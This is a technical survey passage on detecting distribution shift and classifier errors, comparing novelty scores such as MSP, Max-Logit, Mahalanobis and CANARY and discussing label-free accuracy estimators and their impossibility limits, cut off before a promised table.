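Finding the data to set a threshold for new classes is harder. The usual threshold passes 95% of familiar images, but that figure doesn't show how many new objects the detector will miss. Estimating the detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 examples of new classes. If 5% of incoming images show new classes, someone has to examine about 8,000 randomly chosen images to find that many, or 80,000 if the share is 0.5%. Examining only the flagged images takes much less work, but it finds only the new objects the detector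 has already caught.

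## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs detect errors?

Four studies from 2022 and 2023 tested image classifiers, and all four found that detecting unfamiliar inputs does not reliably detect errors. An owner could therefore still benefit from a separate alarm for errors. Work from 2024 to 2026 found much the same with newer scores and networks, although one form of unfamiliarity helped a little in detecting errors.

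### A perfect novelty detector

When a real novelty detector misses a classifier's errors, the cause may be the detector's own mistakes or the choice to detect novelty rather than errors. Guérin and colleagues ruled out the first cause by simulating a novelty detector that makes no mistakes. Researchers know the source of each image in a benchmark, so the simulated detector can flag every image from outside the familiar test set and accept the rest. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

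The experiments used three familiar image sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each was paired with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar test images, and three came from adversarial attacks, which alter an image almost invisibly to make a network fail. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

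In the 18 scenarios with new classes, every alarm flagged a classifier error. But the median recall, the share of the classifier's errors that the detector caught, was below 0.93. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. Recall was lower for altered images and attacks, where many alarms rejected correct labels.

Even a recall of 0.93 depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Let $\pi$ be their share, $e_{out}$ the classifier's error rate on them and $e_{in}$ its error rate on familiar images. A perfect novelty detector catches this share of all errors:

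$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi\, e_{out}}{\pi\, e_{out} + (1-\pi)\, e_{in}}$$

A classifier mislabels every image from a new class, so $e_{out}$ is 1. If it also mislabels 7.5% of familiar images and half of all images are new, a detector that flags exactly the new images has a recall of 93% on the classifier's errors. If only 5% of images are new, recall falls to 41%. The classifier's error rate on familiar images would have to drop to 0.4% to bring recall back to 93%.

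The share of alarms that are real errors is $e_{out}$. The brightened images in the 54 scenarios had three times their normal brightness, which in the earlier example cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.7% to 55.2%. With equal numbers of normal and brightened images, perfect novelty detection would catch 88% of the errors, but 55% of its alarms would be for images the network had classified correctly.

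Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, including MSP, an energy score and the Mahalanobis score. They tested each pair statistically across the 54 scenarios, once on detecting unfamiliar inputs and once on detecting errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which flags any input whose features fall outside a box drawn around the training features, clearly had the highest recall of errors but not of unfamiliar inputs. They chose the thresholds of the other five with the test labels, which shows those detectors at their best. A developer who picks a detector by its results on unfamiliar inputs may pick the wrong one for catching errors.

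### MSP against detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Jaeger and colleagues asked which real score leaves the fewest undetected errors across many kinds of shift. They tested scores from several research communities on six image collections, including wildlife-camera photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, new classes and new subtypes of known classes. To create new subtypes in CIFAR-100, they trained a classifier on the dataset's broad categories but left one narrower class out of each, like the missing breed of ape in the earlier example.

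The table gives their results for a vision transformer, a common type of image network, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. They are comparable only within a row, because the share of unavoidable errors differs between rows.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
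| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis score does worst, relative to MSP, on new subtypes. These images are unfamiliar, so a distance score reacts to them, but the classifier often labels them correctly. Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat the softmax baselines across the range of shifts. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the classifier's confidence in the true class, did not either. They describe the detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs as leading only on new classes that look very different from the training data. In the table, however, the Mahalanobis score also leads on CIFAR-10 images and loses on house numbers.

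The new-class rows exclude familiar images that the classifier mislabels, but a deployed classifier makes errors on both familiar and new classes. The Mahalanobis score's lead on new classes therefore overstates its value as a general error filter. MSP is clearly better on ordinary test images, which contain the excluded errors.

Averly and Chao tested different classifiers on the same ImageNet-R images, which are drawings, paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Their detector was MSP, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs. One classifier was ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and the others were CLIP models, which learn from a much more varied collection of images with text. The last column, the difference between the two before it, is the smallest possible share of all images that the detector accepted with a wrong label.

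| Classifier | Labelled correctly (%) | Accepted by the detector (%) | Accepted with a wrong label, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 36.2 | 71.6 | 35.4 |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | 60.6 | 92.3 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 77.6 | 94.1 | 16.5 |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 8.4 |

MSP becomes a worse novelty detector further down the table because it accepts more and more renditions. However, it is reasonable to accept more labels from the better classifiers. The largest CLIP model labels 87.7% of the renditions correctly, so rejecting them all would discard mostly correct labels. CLIP-ResNet50 is more worrying, because its detector accepts renditions almost as readily as photographs, yet the classifier mislabels two in five renditions.

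Maximum softmax probability (MSP) was generally the best score for catching errors on known classes, but not on new ones. Averly and Chao compared it with four other scores on eight sets of new classes and found no consistent winner. MSP was the best score with CLIP-ResNet50 but fell behind others with the most accurate classifiers.

### A cleaner test of new classes

These results are hard to read because new classes often arrive in a new style as well, which a detector can exploit, as the style-only score did in the test with handwritten digits. In 2023, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate the two. It contains new classes that differ from the 1,000 training classes of ImageNet as little as possible in style. They chose them as follows:

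1. Start from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes come. Its images went through the same collection process.
2. Remove the 1,000 classes and every class above or below them in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. "Frozen dessert" has to go, for example, because it may include pictures of ice cream, a training class.
3. Remove everything that WordNet files under "organism", where its categories are inconsistent. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
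4. Of the 5,074 classes left, keep those that share a direct parent with a training class, as "coffee maker" and "oven" do with "microwave", and compare them with that class by eye. This took 13,831 comparisons instead of about five million, and yielded 1,000 classes.
5. Remove classes that a broader reading of the training classes would already cover, and classes and images that look too much like familiar ones.

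This left 637 classes and 31,807 images, mostly of tools, household objects, buildings and dishes. Because of the third step, the set has no new animal species. It therefore can't test how well a detector flags an unfamiliar bird species when the classifier was trained on dozens of others, which may well be harder than flagging an unfamiliar kitchen tool.

Yang and colleagues first compared new classes with new styles at the same visual distance from the training data. They split ImageNet-OOD (new classes) and ImageNet-R (new styles) into 100 groups each by distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a network trained without labels on other images. At similar distances, three newer detectors (ViM, energy and ReAct) detected new styles more easily than new classes. For the energy score, a fitted line gave an AUROC at zero distance of 85.0% to 87.4% for new styles and 75.5%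 to 77.9% for new classes. For MSP, the two ranges overlapped.

They then ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no distribution, so they argued that every detector should have an AUROC of about 50%. That held for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors ranked heavily blurred photographs as unfamiliar and very noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. The detectors also tended to rank renditions as familiar. These scores therefore partly measure properties of the image that are unrelated to training, such as how much fine detail it has. This fits Li, Lu and colleagues' argument that standard scores don't measure whether an input came from another distribution.

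Scores such as the Mahalanobis distance compare an input with stored features of the training images, so they have a reference even in an untrained network, and the premise does not quite hold for them. A novelty detector of this type could legitimately flag blur as novel. The result for ImageNet-OOD is more useful, because an AUROC near 50% suggests that simple image statistics do not distinguish its new classes from the training classes.

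### Why Max-Logit wins one contest and loses the other

Yang and colleagues' main comparison covers nine scores and 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. One of the scores, Max-Logit, is the classifier's largest output before the softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. OpenImage-O is an older set of new classes from a different source. The new-class columns measure how well a score ranks familiar images above images of new classes. The error column measures how well it ranks correctly labelled familiar images above both mislabelled familiar images and images of new classes. All three columns give average AUROCs in percent.

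| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors, with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

Several scores beat MSP by three to five points on OpenImage-O, but no score beats it by a full point on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the scores disagreed most and found that ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures, while ASH-B tends to flag pictures that contain text. Texture-like pictures seemed to be more common in OpenImage-O, so part of the advantage there probably came from style.

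Max-Logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes, 80.5% against 79.8%, but 2.8 points worse at detecting errors, even though new classes count as errors too. To explain this, Yang and colleagues divided the images into correctly labelled familiar images, mislabelled familiar images and images of new classes, and measured how often each score ranks one group above another.

| Comparison (AUROC, %) | MSP | Max-Logit |
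|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled familiar above new | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Mislabelled familiar above new | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| Correctly labelled familiar above mislabelled familiar | 86.4 | 77.7 |

The new-class AUROC is an average of the top two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. For a network that labels 76% of familiar images correctly, this gives

$$0.76 \times 86.9 + 0.24 \times 54.7 = 79.2$$

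for MSP, and 80.4 for Max-Logit. Max-Logit is a little worse at telling correctly labelled images from new ones. Its whole advantage comes from ranking mislabelled familiar images higher, which the new-class benchmark rewards because those images belong to known classes.

The same behavior hurts error detection. Such a network mislabels 12,000 of 50,000 familiar test images, and ImageNet-OOD adds 31,807 more errors. Weighting the top and bottom rows by these numbers gives an AUROC of 86.8% for MSP and 83.9% for Max-Logit, close to the averages over all 13 networks. Max-Logit scores lower almost entirely because it separates the classifier's mistakes on familiar images from its correct predictions less well than MSP does.

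The way the two scores are calculated suggests why. Softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, while Max-Logit depends on the size of the largest output. Suppose a photograph shows a laptop on a desk, and the outputs for "desk", "laptop" and a third class are 9, 8.5 and 0. The MSP is 0.62, which correctly indicates that the label could be wrong, but the largest output is high because the network recognises both objects. For an unknown object, the outputs might be 5, 3 and 1, giving an MSP of 0.87 but a largest output of only 5. MSP would therefore flag the photograph of the desk first, while Max-Logit would flag the unknown object first.

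An owner who wants to collect new objects has reason to prefer Max-Logit here, since the desk would clutter the collection, although its average gain on ImageNet-OOD is 0.7 points. An owner who wants to stop wrong labels should prefer MSP. The difference is larger for images in new styles. With thresholds that reject 75% of the new objects, MSP also rejects 41.9% of the renditions that the classifier labels correctly, while Max-Logit rejects 58.7% and the nearest-neighbour score rejects 83.1%.

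### What newer scores and networks change

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, also report that the failures of every new-class detector they tested were concentrated on familiar images that the classifier mislabels. Their own detector, AbeT, adjusts the energy score with a factor that the network learns to compute for each input. They suggest that AbeT recognises new objects because training exposes it to misclassified images, and it then treats new objects much like them. If so, errors and new classes produce partly the same signal in a network, which would explain why each is a rough proxy for the other.

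No single detector has proved best since then, either. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) argues that the best detector changes predictably with the geometry of a network's features and the severity of the shift. It proposes using measurements of that geometry to shortlist detectors for a new network, without any unfamiliar data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes in its review of the field that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting failures, and cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no score dominated.

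The most thorough recent test is in "A Canary in the Neural Mine" (October 2026), in which Shin and Kim compared 20 scores on five ImageNet networks. They used 77 shifted test sets: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. They measured how well each score ranked a network's correct labels above its errors. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for three of the networks. Mahalanobis++ is a 2025 revision of the Mahalanobis score that normalises the features first, and TrustScore measures whether an input's neighbours among the training features agree with the label.

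| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Max-Logit | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| TrustScore | 82.6 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 45.6 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| CANARY | 85.5 | 85.8 | 84.1 |

Alone, the distance scores remain much worse than MSP, and on the vision transformer (ViT-B/16) they do no better than guessing. Normalising the features changes little. CANARY, the detector that Shin and Kim propose, combines MSP with a particular kind of distance:

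1. Store the features of the training images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most and discard them. For ViT-B/16, which has 768 features, this leaves a residual of 256.
3. For a new image, take the class that the classifier predicts and measure the distance from the image's residual to the 100th-nearest residual among the stored images of that class.
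4. Convert the distance into the share of correctly labelled validation images that lie further out, and put MSP on the same kind of scale.
5. Add the logarithms of the two numbers, giving MSP a weight of between 0.70 and 0.95. The weight comes from ordinary validation images, so the method needs no shifted data.

The discarded directions mostly carry the differences between classes, which MSP already reflects. Shin and Kim measured this overlap. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all the training images, improved a distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP.

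The choice of distance still mattered on ImageNet-A. Distance to the predicted class helped on every network, while distance to the whole training set helped less and made the combination worse on ViT-B/16. An image that is unusual for a cat gives some evidence against the label "cat", but knowing only that the image is unusual in general is much weaker evidence and can mislead.

Measured by shortfall from a perfect ranking, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 comparisons, and the three losses were tiny. The gains were also small, at 0.08 points of AUROC for ViT-B/16 and 0.88 for EfficientNet-B4, where MSP is weaker. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training show the same pattern, with a gain of 0.08 points for the one where MSP works better and 0.42 for the other. An owner can therefore use ordinary validation data to predict whether the extra distance is worth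 adding.

CANARY's distance can't reveal an error when an image's features are typical of the wrong class, as with the dogs that earlier landed among the cats of a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. CANARY would also give the same distance to the fox and the pencil drawing of a cat from the earlier example, since both sit three units from the cats in the direction the classifier ignores. It can therefore flag the fox only at some risk of flagging the drawing too. The tests contain no new classes, so they don't show how CANARY would handle the mixture of errors and new objects for which Li and colleagues use two thresholds.

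### When novelty is a good proxy for error

Novelty is a good proxy for error when the classifier gets most unfamiliar inputs wrong and most familiar ones right, and when unfamiliar inputs are common enough to account for most of the errors. The classifier always mislabels images from new classes. In a benchmark where half the images are from new classes, the other two conditions usually hold too, which is why the proxy looked good for so long. When new classes make up a more ordinary 5% of images, a perfect new-class detector catches 84% of the errors if the classifier mislabels 1% of familiar images, but only 41% if it mislabels 7.5%.

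When known classes appear in a new style, how well novelty detection finds errors depends on the classifier, even if the images are equally novel. Suppose a fifth of the incoming images are renditions like those in ImageNet-R, and the classifier mislabels 10% of ordinary photographs. If the classifier had ResNet50's accuracy on renditions, a detector that flagged every rendition and no ordinary photographs would catch 61% of all errors, and 64% of the images it flagged would be misclassified. If the classifier had the accuracy of the largest CLIP model on renditions, the same detector would catch 24% of the errors, and only 12% of the flagged images would be misclassified.

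This also limits what an owner can conclude from a published benchmark. A high AUROC for detecting renditions is useful to someone running ResNet50 but almost useless to someone running the larger model. To find out which case applies to them, owners need to measure their classifier's error rate on the unfamiliar inputs, which requires labels.

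## Can harmful shift be recognised without labels?

Owners who can't wait for correct labels want to estimate a model's error rate on new inputs without them, but no method can do this for every kind of shift. Each method works only under some assumption about how the data changed, and the new inputs alone can't confirm that assumption.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose an app labels photographs of sick plants as "fungus" or "mineral deficiency" and is right 95% of the time. It then opens in a new province, where farmers grow a different variety, and 30% of the photographs now come from there. If spots on this variety have the same causes as elsewhere, the app is 95% accurate in the province too, so its overall accuracy stays at 95%. If poor soil in the province produces the spots that mean fungus elsewhere, the app is only 20% accurate there, and its overall accuracy falls to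 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 20 = 72.5%, even though the photographs are the same in both cases.

With a tolerance of ten points, the shift is harmful only in the changed world. The argument that a monitor can't tell the two worlds apart without labels has four premises:

1. The monitor has only the old labelled data, the model, the new photographs and the model's predictions.
2. All of these follow the same distribution in both worlds.
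3. The probability of an alarm depends only on what the monitor has.
4. The owner knows nothing else that rules out either world.

The alarm is therefore equally likely in both worlds. A monitor that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the stable world detects the harm only 5% of the time in the changed world. More photographs don't help, because they would look the same in both worlds too. To do better, the owner needs some labels or a reason to rule out one of the worlds.

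Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an owner knows the full old distribution, including labels, and the new distribution of inputs. The owner can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible labelling rule $P(y \mid x)$ for that data. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data.

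They also show that no single method works for all kinds of shift, even when only two common kinds are possible. For example, suppose a classifier diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. In the old data, half the patients have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 30% of the others, so the error rate is 20%. The share of patients with a fever then falls from 60% to 36%. Under label shift, flu has become rarer, but fever is as common as before among patients with flu and among those without it. In that case, 10% of patients have flu and the error rate is 28%. Under covariate shift, patients with a fever are as likely to have flu as before, and so are patients without one. The error rate is then 17%. If an increase of more than five percentage points in the error rate counts as harmful, the same fall in fevers is harmful under label shift and harmless under covariate shift.

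Earlier impossibility results concern domain adaptation, which is learning a classifier for new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some classifier in the chosen family does well on both, and the labelling rule is the same. If either of the first two is dropped, no algorithm can guarantee success. All five impossibility results that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) list in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* assume an unchanged labelling rule, so that assumption alone is not enough to guarantee success.

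### An unchanged labelling rule

The owner can estimate accuracy by importance weighting if the labelling rule is unchanged and every kind of new input also occurs in the old data. Leest and colleagues did this for the music service. Each old labelled example gets the weight $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, its density in the new data divided by its density in the old. In the flu example, this gives the 17%.

The estimate is wrong if the cause is label shift, and the fever figures can't show which cause applies. Ben David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves learning on one and badly damages it on the other. Weighting also fails for the plant app because the old data contain no leaves of the new variety to weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training a network until old and new inputs look alike has the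 same limit, since it can't create labels where the old data have none.

The rule can also change while the input distribution stays the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which random corruption affects only the new labels. Every weight is then 1, so the estimate equals the old error rate.

### Thresholded confidence

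A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. But calibration often fails on shifted data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that found calibration got worse under shift even where the classifier kept some of its accuracy.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs a weaker condition:

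1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on familiar labelled data.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of these inputs above it equals the accuracy.
3. Estimate the accuracy on new inputs as the share of them above the same threshold.

If the app is 95% accurate on familiar photographs, the threshold is set to pass 95% of them. If it passes 82% of the new photographs, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The estimate is exact only if as many wrong labels fall above the threshold as correct labels fall below it. If there are more of the wrong labels than the correct ones, ATC overestimates the accuracy. That happens in the changed world if the app is as confident about the province's leaves as about any others.

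In their tests, ATC with an entropy-based confidence score gave accuracy estimates that were off by an average of 0.8 points on newly collected ImageNet photographs and 2.7 on satellite images. The average confidence method was off by 6.0 and 12.8 points, although both methods first calibrated confidence on familiar data. ATC did much worse on the four datasets with new subtypes of known classes, where its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, too large for an owner with a tolerance of five points to rely on the estimates.

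The assumption of calibration is also partly circular. An owner could read off the new accuracy from calibrated confidence, or use the new accuracy to recalibrate, but the unlabelled data supply neither. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and finds that one correction to the confidence would restore calibration in every case tested if the new accuracy were known. The paper's label-free estimate tracks the true accuracy better than assuming no change, but it is too high on two datasets.

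### Agreement between models

Separately trained networks often disagree on inputs that they get wrong, and counting disagreements needs no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a regularity in this across more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks. To use it, an owner takes the following steps:

1. Train several networks on the same task, or save copies of one network at different stages of its training. Measure each one's accuracy on familiar labelled data.
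2. For each pair, compute the share of inputs to which both give the same label, once on familiar inputs and once on new ones.
3. Convert the shares with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ that predicts new agreement from familiar agreement.
4. Use the same line to predict each network's new accuracy from its familiar accuracy:

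$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$, a network with 95% accuracy on familiar data should have about 84.5% on the new data.

This works because, when the accuracies of different networks lie close to a line, their agreements lie close to nearly the same line. The owner can check without labels whether the agreements lie close to a line. The next table gives the fit of the agreement line ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) and the average error of each estimate in percentage points. ALine-D is a refined version that also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new inputs. Simple agreement uses the agreement itself as the accuracy estimate.

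| New data | Fit of the agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Simple agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, newly collected | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.974 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras, other locations | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

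The check correctly flagged the tissue slides and the wildlife cameras, where the estimates were worst. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern always holds, and the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for random forests or linear models.

A good fit can't rule out the changed world either. Networks trained on the same leaves would probably all learn that these spots mean fungus, so in the changed world they would agree about the province and be wrong. Their agreements, the line and the estimate would be the same in both worlds. New classes cause a similar problem, because several classifiers that know only airplanes, cats and trucks may all call a dog a cat.

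### Searching for a critic

An owner can instead ask how bad the error could be under any reasonably simple labelling rule. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic $h$, much as Detectron does, to disagree with the deployed model $f$ on new inputs but not on familiar ones. The disagreement discrepancy is

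$$\Delta(f,h) = \text{disagreement on new inputs} - \text{disagreement on familiar inputs}$$

If the critic happened to be the true labelling rule, disagreement would be error, and $\Delta$ would be exactly the rise in the model's error rate. The critic belongs to a limited class, linear classifiers on the network's features or outputs. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the best critic they find in this class has at least as large a discrepancy as the true rule. With $n_S$ familiar and $n_T$ new inputs, the following bound then holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

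$$R_T(f) \le \hat R_S(f) + \hat\Delta(f,h) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

The hats mark values measured on samples. Suppose the plant app is wrong on 5% of familiar photographs, and a critic disagrees with it on 1% of familiar photographs and 31% of new ones, including nearly all those from the province. With 5,000 photographs of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 4.8 points and the bound is about 40%. The bound holds in both worlds, since the actual error rates are 5% and 27.5%. But an owner who withdraws the app because the bound exceeds 15% will also withdraw it in the stable world.

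If the province's leaves have nearly the same features as familiar ones, a linear critic can't disagree about them without also disagreeing about familiar leaves. The discrepancy might then be only three points, giving a bound of about 13%. That bound holds in the stable world but not in the changed one, which the assumption has ruled out without any evidence from the province's labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They defend it by arguing that real labelling rules aren't chosen to make a particular classifier fail. If they were, classifiers would have 0% accuracy on new data, but accuracy that low is almost never seen. If every simple rule that fits the old labels implies a low error, Rosenfeld and Garg consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule.

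Their experiments cover 11 image benchmarks. The table shows how often the true error stayed within each method's prediction, and the average gap between the two. Domain-adversarial training, in the last column, penalises a network if its features reveal whether an input is old or new.

| Method | Error within prediction | Average gap (points) | Error within prediction, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
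| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% |
| Critic on the full features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic on the outputs | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% |
| Critic on the outputs, without the margin | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% |

ATC estimates accuracy without bounding it, so even an unbiased version would be too optimistic about half the time. It was too optimistic in 70% of cases, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that ATC and similar estimators overestimated accuracy most when the true accuracy was low. The critic is safer but much less precise, partly because some test sets had only 68 images, for which the margin alone is at least 18 points.

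Domain-adversarial training makes the bound fail for a reason Rosenfeld and Garg predicted. It removes the differences between old and new inputs that would let a critic disagree with the model only on the new ones, so the discrepancy is small regardless of the true error.

The bound can also fail if training doesn't find the best critic. Disagreement is a count, which gradient training can't maximise directly, so developers use a smoother loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that an unsuitable replacement can underestimate the discrepancy, making the bound lower than the true error. The paper tests replacement losses on natural shifts and on new data chosen to be difficult.

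The two-worlds argument also applies to the label-free alarms described earlier. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues state that D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* says the calibration assumptions behind label-free monitors are "difficult to validate", and that such monitors typically need many inputs.

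### What a few labels buy

Labels can separate the two worlds quickly. If the owner sends 20 randomly chosen plants to a laboratory and treats four or more errors as a sign of harm, the false alarm rate in the stable world is 1.6% and the detection rate in the changed world is 84%. Testing five random plants from the province, with two or more errors as the sign, works better with a quarter of the labels: the false alarm rate is 2.3% and the detection rate is 99.3%.

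The app's owner knows where each photograph was taken. In other applications, a novelty detector could be used to choose the group to sample. The five plants should be drawn at random from the group, because the most unusual ones may have a higher error rate than the rest.

Five labels are enough to detect only severe harm. If the app were 80% accurate in the province, its overall accuracy would be 90.5%, and the same five-label rule would detect the problem only 26% of the time. When the harm is close to the tolerance, the owner still needs hundreds or thousands of outcomes, as in the tests of overall performance. Labels from the province also don't show whether the rule for labelling familiar plants has changed, so some should come from a random sample of all photographs.

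With so few labels, evaluating the old model is safer than training a new one. "Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift" points out that a flexible model retrained on a few new labels may fit random noise in them and become less reliable even when nothing has changed.

### Suspicion and proof

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the new error rate exceeds the limit, so an alarm is strong statistical evidence of harm. Rosenfeld and Garg's method gives an upper bound on the error rate. A low bound can show that the shift is harmless if the method's assumption holds, but a high bound means only that harm is possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a similar formal setting, in which a learner with labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs must either return a classifier with low error or reject the new data.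 Rejection doesn't mean that the old classifier would have failed.

A label-free alarm can be a good reason to collect labels even when it is often false. Suppose one in ten shifts is harmful, and the alarm sounds for 95% of harmful shifts and 43% of benign ones, the rates that Nguyen and colleagues measured for CALD on one of their two models. In 100 shifts, the alarm would sound about 48 times, and about four in five of those alarms would be false. That is too many false alarms to justify withdrawing the model each time, but testing five plants after each alarm would take about 240 laboratory tests, compared with 500 for testing after every shift.

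An owner who tests plants only after an alarm will miss harm that leaves the inputs unchanged, as with the randomly corrupted labels. Sending a few random plants to the laboratory every month would detect such harm eventually, even if the monitor never raises an alarm.

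## Is an unfamiliar input harmless whenever the model gets it right?

The plant app's owner can send leaves to a laboratory and count the wrong labels, but this treats every correct label as harmless. Failure detection relies on the same assumption. It is doubtful when the model only guessed, when it used a cue that may soon disappear, or when its few errors are very serious. With text, it can also be unclear which answers are correct.

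### Correct guesses on unreadable images

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and ink completely covers the lesion in 100 of them. The classifier answers "benign" for all 100, and 80 of the lesions are in fact benign. A perfect failure detector would flag only the 20 misclassified photographs, but no real detector could do this because nothing in the photographs distinguishes those 20 from the other 80. Flagging all 100 would be sensible, yet a benchmark would count 80 of those alarms as false.

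Chow's rule avoids the problem because it defers based on the probability of an error and how bad an error is relative to a second look. Each covered photograph has a 20% chance of a wrong label, so an owner who considers a wrong label 20 times as bad as a second look should defer all 100, including the 80 that the model labels correctly. Flagging likely errors is therefore still a sound aim, and the problem comes from grading the detector on individual outcomes.

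The rule needs the right probability, though, and the network may not provide it. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, found that artefacts in medical images do not consistently make a network less certain. If the network gives a covered lesion a 99% probability of being benign, a threshold on that probability accepts the prediction.

### Which covariate shifts should a model handle?

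Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task unanswerable. For example, ink can hide the evidence needed for a diagnosis without changing the list of possible diagnoses. They think a model should not generalise to such images, and that a detector should flag them even if the model happens to label them correctly. Yang, Zhou and Liu, by contrast, want detectors to pass every image of a known class. Anthony and colleagues borrow the idea of a model's scope from Guérin and colleagues, but Guérin and colleagues count every correctly labelled input as in scope, including lucky guesses.

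They concede that nobody has a universal boundary between the shifts a model should handle and those a detector should flag. They therefore chose the artefacts in advance and tested 40 detectors on them. The main experiment used photographs of skin lesions:

1. Train networks to separate malignant from benign lesions on about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts.
2. Sort other photographs, which do contain ink or a colour chart, by the colour of the artefact. Count a colour as similar if it is close to the average colour of a lesion.
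3. Measure how well each detector separates each group from ordinary photographs, averaging over 25 trained networks.
4. Recolour the charts digitally and repeat the test, to check that colour itself makes the difference.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for three familiar scores.

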